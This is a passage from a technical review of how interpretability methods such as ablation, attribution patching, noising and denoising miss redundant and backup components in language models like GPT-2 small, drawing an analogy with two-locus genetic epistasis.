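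Neurons called erasers explained another part of the compensation for a lost head. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP layer often offset at least a tenth of the loss of one particular head. Because different neurons did this on different prompts, a researcher could not simply add one of them to a circuit as the head's backup.

Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup name movers of GPT-2 small move names on some ordinary text even when the model is intact. They also began to do so on the IOI task when the researchers gave them the input that the name movers normally receive. One explanation is that several heads can do the same job, and the output of the first to do it signals to later heads that the job is done. Without that signal, a later head does it. Other heads may have no such substitutes. The researchers noticed no self-repair for induction heads, which look for an earlier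 occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, although they did not test this systematically.

They expect self-repair to do limited harm to circuit research. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a head that loses much of its measured effect will usually still stand out. This reasoning doesn't apply to backup heads, whose own measured effects may be tiny.

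### Removing the name movers and their backups together

Gong and colleagues returned to GPT-2 small to measure how much single ablation misses. They used a simpler set of prompts, on which the intact model's margin was 2.57, and ablated heads by replacing their outputs with zeros.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate drops | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
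| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the name movers lowers the margin to 2.29, and removing the backups has about the same effect. Removing both groups lowers the margin by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the effects of removing the eleven heads individually. For random sets of the same size, the joint effect is close to the sum of the individual effects.

Removing all the name movers, or all the backups, would do no more damage than single ablation predicts. The extra damage appears only when heads from both groups are missing.

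Even so, the eleven heads are not jointly necessary for the task. Without them, about half the margin remains, and the model still scores the right name higher in 71% of prompts.

The direct contributions of the heads show where the compensation comes from:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
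| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

Slightly more than half of the compensation comes from heads not listed as backups. Some of this probably comes from the negative name movers suppressing the correct name less, as Wang and colleagues saw, which would make that part erasure rather than redundancy.

### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup head can look irrelevant in the intact model on three measurements: its activity, the slope of the output with respect to that activity, and the effect of ablating it.

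It uses a small example. Let q be 1 when the main heads work and 0 when they are gone, and let a be the activity of a backup, which is 1 unless the backup is ablated. The output is

q + (1 − q)a.

This is the OR pattern, because the output is 1 if either q or a is 1. In the intact model q is 1, so the second term vanishes and the output does not depend on a. Its slope with respect to a is therefore zero, and ablating the backup changes nothing. An irrelevant head with an activity of 1 has the same three measurements, so any score calculated from them is the same for both heads. Once the main heads are ablated, q is 0 and the output equals a. Ablating the backup then reduces the output to 0, while ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

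The real backup heads are well short of this extreme. Ablating one lowers the margin by an average of 0.046 in the intact model and 0.102 once the name mover heads have been ablated.

The proof also does not rule out measurements of how heads relate to one another or to the prompt. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their activity rose and fell with that of the name movers, the backups ranked near the top. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name worked even better. Neither method uses ablation, but the first requires already knowing which heads are the name movers, and the second requires knowing what the backups should attend to.

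### Ranking heads by how much their effect grows

The method that Gong and colleagues propose, conditional co-ablation, compares each head's effect before and after the removal of a chosen "primary" set, here the three name movers. A head's score is

(size of its effect with the primary set removed) − (size of its effect in the intact model).

They measure the size of an effect as the variance of the changes in all the tokens' logits, weighting each token by the probability that the intact model gave it. Changes to likely next tokens therefore count most, and a change that raises every logit equally has a measured size of zero. This variance can be calculated without knowing the right answer.

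Without the subtraction, a head that was already important on its own would also rank highly. The subtraction leaves the part of the head's effect that depends on the primary set, including interactions with single primary heads and with groups of them. In this circuit the groups added little, since a version that used only pairwise interactions did almost as well.

Gong and colleagues evaluated the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking gives an AUC of about 0.5.

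| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Replacing a head's output with its mean instead of zero raises the AUC of single ablation to 0.753, against 0.974 for conditional co-ablation. Even with an AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads are on the original list of backups.

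That list is an imperfect standard. Wang and colleagues chose its eight heads because they had large effects after the name movers were removed, which favors a method that looks for growth after the same removal. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing anything, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, three of which were on the original list. Conditional co-ablation identified these five with an AUC of 0.983, while single ablation scored 0.444, slightly worse than guessing. Single ablation's low score is less surprising given that the heads were selected partly for contributing little in the intact model.

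In a stronger check, Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three heads would expose the same backups. They took 5,000 random sets of three and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and how far they shifted the model's output. The AUC averaged about 0.40 when these served as the primary set. So the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not just to damage of a certain size.

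Layer normalisation does not explain the result either. When the researchers held the rescaling at its intact values, the AUC rose to 0.983, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth.

### Steady and recruited backups

One component can back up another in two ways. A steady backup contributes the same amount whether or not the other component works, while a recruited backup contributes more when the other is gone.

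Ablating one head at a time can detect steady backups if the researcher measures the margin. Counting correct answers can hide them, because a threshold can make two additive effects look like an OR pattern, in which either head alone is enough. A recruited backup is harder to find because it restores the margin itself.

The backup name movers add 0.57 to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 once the name movers are removed. To test whether this increase matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups' outputs at their intact-model values, so the backups could not respond to the loss. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

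That is only about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' direct contribution. Other heads may in turn have compensated for the freeze.

Freezing the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest caused a larger loss, 0.90, although only half of them were on the list of backups. Freezing eight random heads caused an average loss of 0.27, with wide variation. But a large loss does not prove that the frozen heads are backups. The heads that a gradient-based score ranked highest included none of the listed backups, yet freezing them caused a loss of 1.36. One possible reason is that an eraser would normally suppress the right name less after the ablation, and freezing it prevents that change.

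The completeness test also gives a mixed result. Gong and colleagues applied it with the name movers as the only removed set. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups. Adding the original list of backups reduced it to 0.30, and adding Gong and colleagues' eight highest-ranked heads instead reduced it to 0.24. Choosing heads by their effect after the removal reduced it to 0.18, even though this method found only one of the listed backups. A small gap for one removed set can come from heads that happen to respond by the right amount.

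### Other circuits and other models

Researchers have found self-repair in many models, but the comparison of 1.30 with 0.67 comes from one task in a model released in 2019. Evidence from other tasks and models is weaker or less direct.

Gong and colleagues first tested their score on other circuits within GPT-2 small. They removed one of four groups of heads, then froze each remaining head in turn to see how much repair depended on it. The rank correlation between this repair and their score averaged 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It was positive in 11 of 12 tests, but only about 0.2 for the name movers and close to zero for heads that detect repeated tokens. Most heads probably do little repair, so much of their ranking by repair may be noise. Even so, the score is a poor guide to how much repair any given head does.

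They then tested eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten further heads, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting repeated text. Removing the ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing ten random heads in every model, by an average factor of 6.7. For heads chosen by single ablation, the average factor was 4.2. In three of the eight models, removing these heads did more damage than removing those chosen by conditional co-ablation.

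The average depends heavily on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the factors were 22.5 and 3.2. Without it, single ablation has the higher average, at 4.4 against 3.6. The test also measures only total damage and does not compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones, so it cannot show whether the ten heads are backups or simply important. If Rushing and Nanda are right that models do not repair the loss of induction heads, these heads may also be a poor choice for studying backups.

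Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied another task in GPT-2 small, continuing sequences such as "February, March, April". They removed components one after another, leaving each one out unless its removal brought performance below 80% of the original. This procedure can find one member of a redundant pair but misses the other. The first member can be removed without any loss, but the second then becomes indispensable and stays in the circuit. Which one stays depends on the order of removal.

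The most extreme joint effects come from much smaller networks. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained ten transformers, each with 16 attention heads and four MLP blocks, to sort lists of numbers. Ye then looked for components that ranked much higher by gradient than by the effect of ablating them. Ablating a single one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and ablating all of them in a model together lowered it by 43.8 points.

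Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, but that ratio compares the joint loss with the average of the single losses instead of their sum. The models had three or four such heads each on average, so the sum would be around 11 points and the joint loss about four times that. The results varied widely. In two models, joint ablation reduced accuracy from above 70% to zero, although the single losses had averaged less than 3 points. In another, the joint loss was 14 points and the average single loss was 9, which gives no sign of redundancy.

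Ye selected these components partly because removing each one alone had little effect, and did not compare them with random groups of the same size. In a network with only 20 components, removing several at once could do serious damage even if none of them were backups. Ye leaves open whether the pattern holds in models trained on ordinary text.

Results for MLP layers and neurons raise the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the IOI task after they removed any single MLP layer except the first. When they removed all eleven others together, the margin fell from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name. The layers could be redundant, or the model could have failed because it lost most of its MLP layers at once.

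Li and Subramani controlled for size when they ablated groups of neurons in models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Removing the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts eliminated about 50 percentage points more of the model's original accuracy than removing random neurons, so these groups clearly matter for the tasks. But they did not ablate the neurons one at a time, so the result does not show whether single ablation would have missed the neurons' importance.

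## What attribution scores and patching miss

Testing every component by exact ablation is often impractical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on a single 1,024-token prompt. Researchers therefore often use attribution scores, and many use patching between two prompts. These substitutes can miss redundant pairs, as single ablation does, and some also miss components that single ablation would find.

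### Gradients in the intact model

Gradients measure the effect of small changes, so the four patterns need formulas that also accept values between 0 and 1. The table uses the simplest ones. The gradient with respect to a is 1 − b for OR and 1 − 2b for XOR. When B is working (b = 1), these gradients are 0 and −1.

| Pattern | Formula | Gradient at (1,1) | Integrated gradient from (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
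| **AND** | ab | 1 | 1/2 |
| **OR** | a + b − ab | 0 | 1/2 |
| **XOR** | a + b − 2ab | −1 | 0 |
| **Addition** | (a + b)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The gradients equal the single-ablation effects because each formula's output changes at a constant rate as a goes from 1 to 0. A gradient score taken in the intact model therefore detects XOR pairs and misses OR pairs.

Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the model's actual state, then multiply that average by the change in the component. Suppose both components, a and b, equal t as t rises from 0 to 1. The OR gradient is then 1 − t, which averages 1/2, and the XOR gradient is 1 − 2t, which averages 0. These averages are also the Shapley values, because raising t has the same effect here as raising the keep rate.

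Each component scores zero under XOR regardless of the exact formula, because integrated gradients always add up to the total change in output along the path. The XOR output is 0 at both ends, so two components with interchangeable roles must each score zero. The score of 1/2 under OR depends on moving both components together. If only a changes while b stays at 1, the path gives the exact effect of ablating A alone, which is zero.

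### Saturation and cancellation

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching a component by multiplying the gradient at that component by the difference between its activations on a corrupted prompt and on the original prompt. Scoring every component takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the scores as a filter and patching the highest-ranked components exactly. Exact patching reveals which of these components scored too high, but it misses components whose scores were too low for them to be selected.

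They found two causes of scores that are too low. One is saturation. Suppose the output is 1/(1 + e^(−10(a + b − 1.5))), a steep S-shaped curve. The output is 0.993 when both components work and 0.007 when only one does. This is an AND pattern, so ablating either component lowers the output by almost 1. But the slope at the top of the curve is only about 0.07, so the gradient estimate is too small by a factor of about 15.

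Attention can saturate in the same way. Softmax turns a head's raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1, and a weight already close to 1 hardly responds to a small change in its score. Kramár and colleagues therefore calculate the patched attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. For all the heads together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

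The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components. If the direct effect is +1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total effect is 0.1. If a 10% error puts the indirect effect at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop gave higher ranks to three neurons that ordinary attribution patching had ranked far too low. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits the explanation, but the third had no direct effect.

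Both corrections bring the estimate closer to the effect of patching one component in the intact model. For an OR pair that effect is zero, so even a perfect estimate would miss the pair. Kramár and colleagues suggest that GradDrop may partly correct for compensation by later components, but the correction helps detect only the main component. In the earlier example of a dormant backup, the output is q + (1 − q)a, where q is the main heads and a is the backup. Setting the gradient through the backup's layer to zero changes the gradient for q from 0 to 1. In a 12-layer model, dropping this one layer gives the main heads a GradDrop score of 1/11. The backup's gradient is 1 − q whichever layer the method drops, which is zero while the main heads work.

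Gong and colleagues compared several of these scores on the backup name movers of GPT-2 small, again by AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Intact | 0.581 |
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| AtP*, the corrected version, with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Gradient | Name movers removed | 0.767 |
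| Growth in effect, estimated from gradients | Both | 0.938 |
| Growth in effect, from exact ablation | Both | 0.941 |

Measuring effects exactly instead of estimating them with gradients makes little difference. In the intact model, exact ablation does slightly worse than attribution patching, and the gradient estimate of growth does almost as well as exact conditional co-ablation. The large improvement comes from measuring each head both with and without the name movers.

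Integrated gradients did worst, although in theory they give each member of an OR pair half the credit. This may be because the score multiplies the gradient by the difference in a head's own output between the two prompts. A recruited backup head outputs little while the main heads work, so this difference may be small even if the gradient becomes steep along the path.

### Redundancy inside one attention head

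*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports OR patterns on a smaller scale, between the tokens that a single head attends to. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Suppressing the first token's attention score shifts its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Suppressing the scores of both tokens shifts all the weight to the third token and the output falls to 0, so the two scores are a jointly necessary set.

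Edin and colleagues show that gradients miss such a set too. The gradient of the output with respect to token j's score is

sⱼ × Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where s is a token's attention weight, g is the rate at which the output changes with that weight, and the sum runs over the other tokens. For two tokens that carry the same information, the difference in brackets is zero. A token with different information contributes only in proportion to its weight, which may be tiny.

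Their correction flattens the attention weights during the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and the same three values, the gradient for the first token is 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01. At their setting, the weights become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the product rises to about 0.04.

A second correction deals with AND patterns, which gradients count twice. A raw attention score is the product of a query and a key. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, the product is 180, and removing the input removes all 180. The gradient method counts that loss once through the query and once through the key, giving 360, so Edin and colleagues halve the total. They also hold layer normalisation fixed, which removes the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda identified as a source of self-repair.

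Edin and colleagues found redundant attention scores in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 occurrences per input, depending on the model and dataset. With all three corrections, their method averaged 2.13 on a benchmark of how much of a model's performance the selected circuits preserve, compared with 1.56 for the best integrated-gradient method. On a second measure, which disregards whether a connection helps or hurts, the two methods scored about the same, so the gain may come partly from better distinguishing helpful connections from harmful ones.

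The flattening, which corrects for redundancy, seems to contribute least. Edin and colleagues tested each correction by leaving it out while scoring the words of a text. Leaving out the flattening usually changed the results by a few hundredths, while leaving out the halving often made them much worse. In one case the score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the flattening and to 0.09 without the halving. The flattening also works only within a head, so it doesn't directly help find a backup in another head.

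### Noising and denoising

Patching can go in either direction. Noising puts an activation from the corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. If we count a component as working when it has its clean activation, noising corresponds to a keep rate of 1 and denoising to a keep rate of 0.

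Heimersheim and Nanda point out that noising finds AND pairs and misses OR pairs, while denoising does the reverse. Both detect XOR pairs, with opposite signs.

Denoising a component also restores any clean information the component had already read. In one of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, but denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps.

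Patching in either direction misses components that do the same thing on both prompts. If one prompt is about which country Angela Merkel leads and the other is about which country Joe Biden leads, patching can find the components that distinguish the two people, but not those that make the answer a country. Zero ablation might find those.

Chen and colleagues use noising and denoising to sort connections into gates. A connection that only noising detects belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising detects belongs to an OR gate, and one that both detect belongs to an addition gate. Both also detect XOR, so this scheme would label an XOR pair as addition. XOR pairs are probably rare in that group in GPT-2 small, though, because removing a second connection added to the damage instead of undoing it.

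Chen and colleagues also work out that the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour contains every connection in the AND and addition gates but only one from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour contains every connection in the OR and addition gates but only one from each AND gate. Even a perfect search for the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour will therefore discard backup connections.

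Which of an OR gate's connections survive depends on the search method. A greedy noising search works like Lan and colleagues' one-by-one removal, so it keeps one connection from each OR gate, and the order of removal determines which one. Methods that learn which connections to keep also end up with one, determined by their starting values. Gradient methods score each connection while all the others are intact, so they find none of the gate's connections.

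If this is right, circuits found by greedy or learned searches should vary more between runs than those found by gradient searches. Chen and colleagues built 30 circuits with each method, using different random seeds, and counted how many connections differed between pairs of circuits. On the IOI task, with circuits of 5,000 connections, combining noising and denoising reduced the average difference by about 510 connections for the learned method and 127 for the greedy search, but by only 15 for the gradient method.

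Removing a combined circuit also damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. But the two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show a practical advantage.

The sorting also depends on the sizes of the circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some addition connections appear only in the larger one and are counted as AND. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving both circuits the same number of connections, but they have no independent evidence that the true numbers are equal. The counts also depend on the search method, since greedy search found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and addition connections, while the other two methods found far fewer OR connections. The experiments therefore don't show how common redundancy is in GPT-2 small.

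### The interaction inside a noising score

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how far noising and denoising disagree about individual components. They compare four runs, in which the component is clean or corrupted and the rest of the model is clean or corrupted. Let f(1,0) be the output when only the component is clean. The noising effect is then f(1,1) − f(0,1), the denoising effect is f(1,0) − f(0,0), and

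noising effect = denoising effect + interaction.

The denoising effect is called "pure" because it passes only through the component. The interaction is the extra effect the component has when the rest of the model is clean. Its sign is opposite to that of the interaction term for a pair of components, so redundancy makes it negative.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt contained three different names, so no name was repeated. The table shows five heads' effects on the margin between the right name and the wrong one.

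| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 8.6 | Steers name movers away from it | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |

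Noising hides most of the effect of head 9.9, the strongest name mover, and makes head 9.6 look like one of the most harmful heads in the model. The four backups that behave most like name movers drop from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128.

Denoising misses a different group, the nine heads that detect the repeated name or help detect it. Noising ranks all nine in its top 26, while denoising's top 26 includes only one of them, head 5.5. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads alone has almost no effect.

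The two rankings agree closely when the prompts are similar. In GPT-2 small, their rank correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differed by one word, but 0.509 on the IOI prompts with three new names. It was as low as 0.15 on IOI in GPT-2 medium, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than, a task that asks for a year later than a given one.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on how much the patch changes the component, how much the corrupted prompt changes the rest of the model, and how curved the later computation is. Similar prompts make the first two small, so noising and denoising can agree even if the components don't work independently. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swapped the two names, the correlation between noising and denoising rose to 0.919, but none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising.

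Some artificial test cases also hide the problem. Researchers often test circuit methods on transformers compiled from short hand-written programs, whose true circuits they know. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component on any input.

Individual scores also fail to predict the effect of ablating many heads together. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowered the margin by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raised the margin by 1.08.

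MLP blocks show the same effect on a smaller scale. In the Greater-Than task, ablating the layer 1 block lowers performance by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 block lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107. The interaction term is +0.216, so the blocks partly compensate for each other.

Two components can have a positive interaction term without being redundant. The heads that steer attention away from the repeated name have positive terms with both negative name movers, which lower the correct name's score. When head 8.6, one of the heads that steer attention, is removed, the negative name movers lower that score only half as much, but neither kind of head can perform the other's function.

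### Do the backups respond to the missing name movers?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how much more each of the eight backup name movers matters once the three main name movers are removed. This increase is the interaction term between that backup head and the three main name movers as a group. The first four heads in the table behave most like name movers.

| Backup head | Noising effect in the intact model | Increase without the name movers |
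|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | +0.113 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | +0.110 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | +0.177 | +0.097 |
| 9.7 | +0.336 | +0.028 |
| 11.9 | +0.045 | +0.066 |
| 10.2 | +0.052 | +0.260 |
| 11.2 | −0.359 | +0.596 |
| **Average** | **+0.056** | **+0.132** |

Three of the four name-mover-like heads contribute about the same amount whether or not the name movers work, which makes them steady backups. This seems to conflict with the success of conditional co-ablation, which identifies the same eight heads by their growth.

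Gong and colleagues mainly ablated heads by replacing their activations with zeros, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from a prompt with other names. A name mover patched with those activations still copies a name, though an irrelevant one. If a copied name is the signal that keeps later heads dormant, as in Rushing and Nanda's explanation of self-repair, the patch might leave that signal in place.

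The evidence gives this explanation only limited support. Conditional co-ablation worked slightly better with means than with zeros, so its success doesn't depend on using zeros. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared mean ablation with activations from another prompt for six pairs of MLP blocks in a different task, Greater-Than. The interaction terms had the same signs in all six pairs, although the two positive ones were somewhat smaller with activations from another prompt. Neither comparison covers the eight backup heads with both methods.

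Differences other than the ablation value could explain the conflict. The name movers are heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't receive output from any of them, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and 10.0 is in a later layer. Ablating the name movers therefore can't recruit 9.0 and 9.7 as backups, whatever replacement value the researcher uses. Any interaction must arise later in the model.

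The studies also measure different things. The list of eight backups is based on direct contributions to the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead measure the total effect of patching each head, which can stay the same if other heads compensate in turn. Gong and colleagues rank heads by changes in the logits of all tokens, not just the margin between two names. A high AUC requires only that the backups' effects grow more than those of most other heads, so small increases are enough if most heads show almost none.

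The average results are not far apart. After the name movers were removed, the mean effect of ablating one backup rose from 0.056 to 0.189 in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments and from 0.046 to 0.102 in Gong and colleagues'. Head 11.2 accounts for more than half of the increase in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments. The backups respond as a group, although several hardly respond individually. Measuring all eight heads on the same prompts with both replacement values would show how much the choice of value matters.

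Head 11.2 also shows that the choice of heads to remove matters. Its interaction term is 0.008 with head 9.9 alone and 0.596 with all three name movers. A test that paired each head only with 9.9, the strongest name mover, would have missed this interaction.

### Averages over many ablations

Researchers can rely less on the intact model by averaging over many partly ablated versions of it. Neuron Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2020, estimates each neuron's Shapley value by sampling. COAR, a 2024 method by Harshay Shah, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Madry, ablates random sets of components and fits a linear regression to predict the output from the components that remain. If components are ablated independently, each one's regression coefficient is its average effect at the chosen keep rate. When each component has a 0.9 probability of being kept, for example, each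 member of an OR pair scores only 0.1 and each member of an XOR pair scores −0.8.

Kramár and colleagues use a similar average to check whether attribution patching has missed anything important. They patch random sets of components and, for each component, compare the average result when the set includes it with the average when it doesn't. The method assumes that effects roughly add up, and they show that in a simple model, interactions bias its estimates in proportion to the share of components patched. In an OR pair, patching either component alone in the intact model has no effect, so the estimate for each consists entirely of this bias.

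An average can also hide a large effect in a real model. The 118 heads outside the IOI circuit raise the margin by 1.44 when the circuit works and lower it by 1.08 when it doesn't. If the whole circuit worked in about 43% of runs, their average effect would be zero. Testing these heads only in an intact model would show that they matter, but not that their effect can reverse.

Aghilar and colleagues argue that no single number can represent unique, redundant and synergistic effects at once. Their proof uses the three-way XOR, in which some standard scores are zero for every pair. Other scores are 1/4 or −1/4 for each pair, as if the pairs interacted. They present this as an exact failure on one example and don't claim to prove that such scores fail everywhere.

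Their alternative records a component's effect against every background and gives three numbers. The unique part is its smallest effect. The redundant part is its effect when everything else is ablated, minus the smallest effect. The synergistic part is its largest effect minus its effect when everything else is ablated. Applied to the strength of the behaviour in the four two-component patterns, this gives:

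| Pattern | Average effect (Shapley value) | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AND** | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **OR** | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **XOR** | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Addition** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The three numbers distinguish AND, OR and addition, which the average can't do. They also distinguish XOR from OR, because XOR gives a negative unique part, which means the component does harm against some background.

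Aghilar and colleagues studied ten IOI heads and found that name mover 9.6 had a unique part of −1.214. This fits Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that the head helps when restored alone and hurts in the intact model. Both groups also found that induction heads work together with the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Aghilar and colleagues measured a synergy of 0.383 and a redundancy of 0.003 for such pairs.

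The results for pairs of name movers are less clear. Aghilar and colleagues describe heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but their name-mover pairs average 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy. Each pair's score is its largest interaction of that kind across 256 backgrounds, so one pair can score highly on both.

Testing every background is feasible for ten heads, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations, so researchers would have to sample them. If the sample omits the background in which a head has the least effect, the head's unique contribution will look larger than it is.

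## Where network components differ from genes

The comparison with two-locus disease suggests an argument against testing network components one at a time:

1. A scan of single loci misses diseases that follow an exclusive-or (XOR) pattern.
2. A scan of single components measures the same kind of quantity as a scan of single loci.
3. Neural networks contain XOR dependences between components.
4. A scan of single components therefore misses those dependences.

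The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is true only with a qualification. Once qualified, the premises no longer support the conclusion for single ablation.

### Which genetic scans miss XOR

*A complete classification of epistatic two-locus models* notes that most statistical methods for mapping genes, including linkage analysis, use only the effects of individual loci. Some of these methods can still detect XOR diseases. An association scan misses both loci only if the genotype frequencies balance at each, as in M170 when half the population is heterozygous at each locus. Even then, a linkage scan of affected siblings can find them.

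Without the balance, at least one locus has an effect of its own. Urbanowicz and colleagues call this impure epistasis and expect it to be easier to detect, because a search can use the visible locus to find its partner. The first premise therefore holds for association scans only at particular allele frequencies, which are easy to arrange in a simulation but would be a coincidence in a real population.

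### What a single ablation measures

The second premise fails for single ablation. Ablating one component leaves its partner working instead of averaging over the partner's states, so an XOR dependence between them shows at full strength.

The premise holds for averages over random masks, each of which lists the components to ablate in one run. In these averages, the keep rate corresponds to the share of heterozygotes in M170.

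A good argument for the comparison is that researchers usually average a single ablation over many prompts, and the partner component is not equally active on all of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its MLP sub-blocks, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those experts raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. Most neurons therefore do little on any one token, and an ablation score averaged over a text already covers many states of the partner. In an XOR pair where A is always active and B is active on half the tokens, ablating A raises the output on half the tokens and lowers it on the rest, so the average effect is zero even though B has not been ablated.

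A researcher can measure an ablation's effect on every token and square the effects before averaging them, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. A geneticist can't do the same, because each person has only one genotype and nobody observes how that person would have fared with another. Variation in activity across tokens does not reliably expose redundancy, because two neurons that back each other up probably fire on the same tokens, so one is usually working whenever the other matters.

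### How much evidence there is for each pattern

There is good evidence of redundancy between components. GPT-2 small has backup name movers, and Chen and colleagues found OR gates throughout the same model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

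That result fits redundancy but doesn't prove it, because the model gets a fact wrong only once the right answer loses its lead. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 and each of 40 neurons adds 0.1 to the lead. A researcher would have to ablate 20 of them to erase the lead, even though ablating any one alone lowers it by the full 0.1. Measuring the lead, instead of just whether the answer is right, would distinguish this case from an OR pattern.

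There is little evidence for XOR between components. Li and Reich remark that XOR between inputs is a favourite function for showing what neural networks can do and linear methods cannot, but a network can compute it with units that single ablation detects.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the nearest thing to XOR between components in two attention heads of GPT-2 small, whose effects on the indirect object identification task change sign when the name movers are removed. Head 11.2 lowers the margin between the right and wrong names by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 without the name movers. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, lowers the margin by 1.25 in the intact model and raises it by 0.27 without them. The average effect of head 11.2 would be zero if the name movers all worked in 40% of runs and were all missing in the rest. For head 10.7, the average would be zero if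 they all worked in about 18% of runs.

In a true XOR pair, the effect of removing either component reverses depending on whether the other works. Here, only the effect of removing these two heads seems to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that removing the name movers slightly lowers the margin when the two heads work, and the positive interaction terms imply that it lowers the margin more when either head is missing. The pattern is closer to suppression in yeast, where a second deletion repairs the damage from the first, than to M170.

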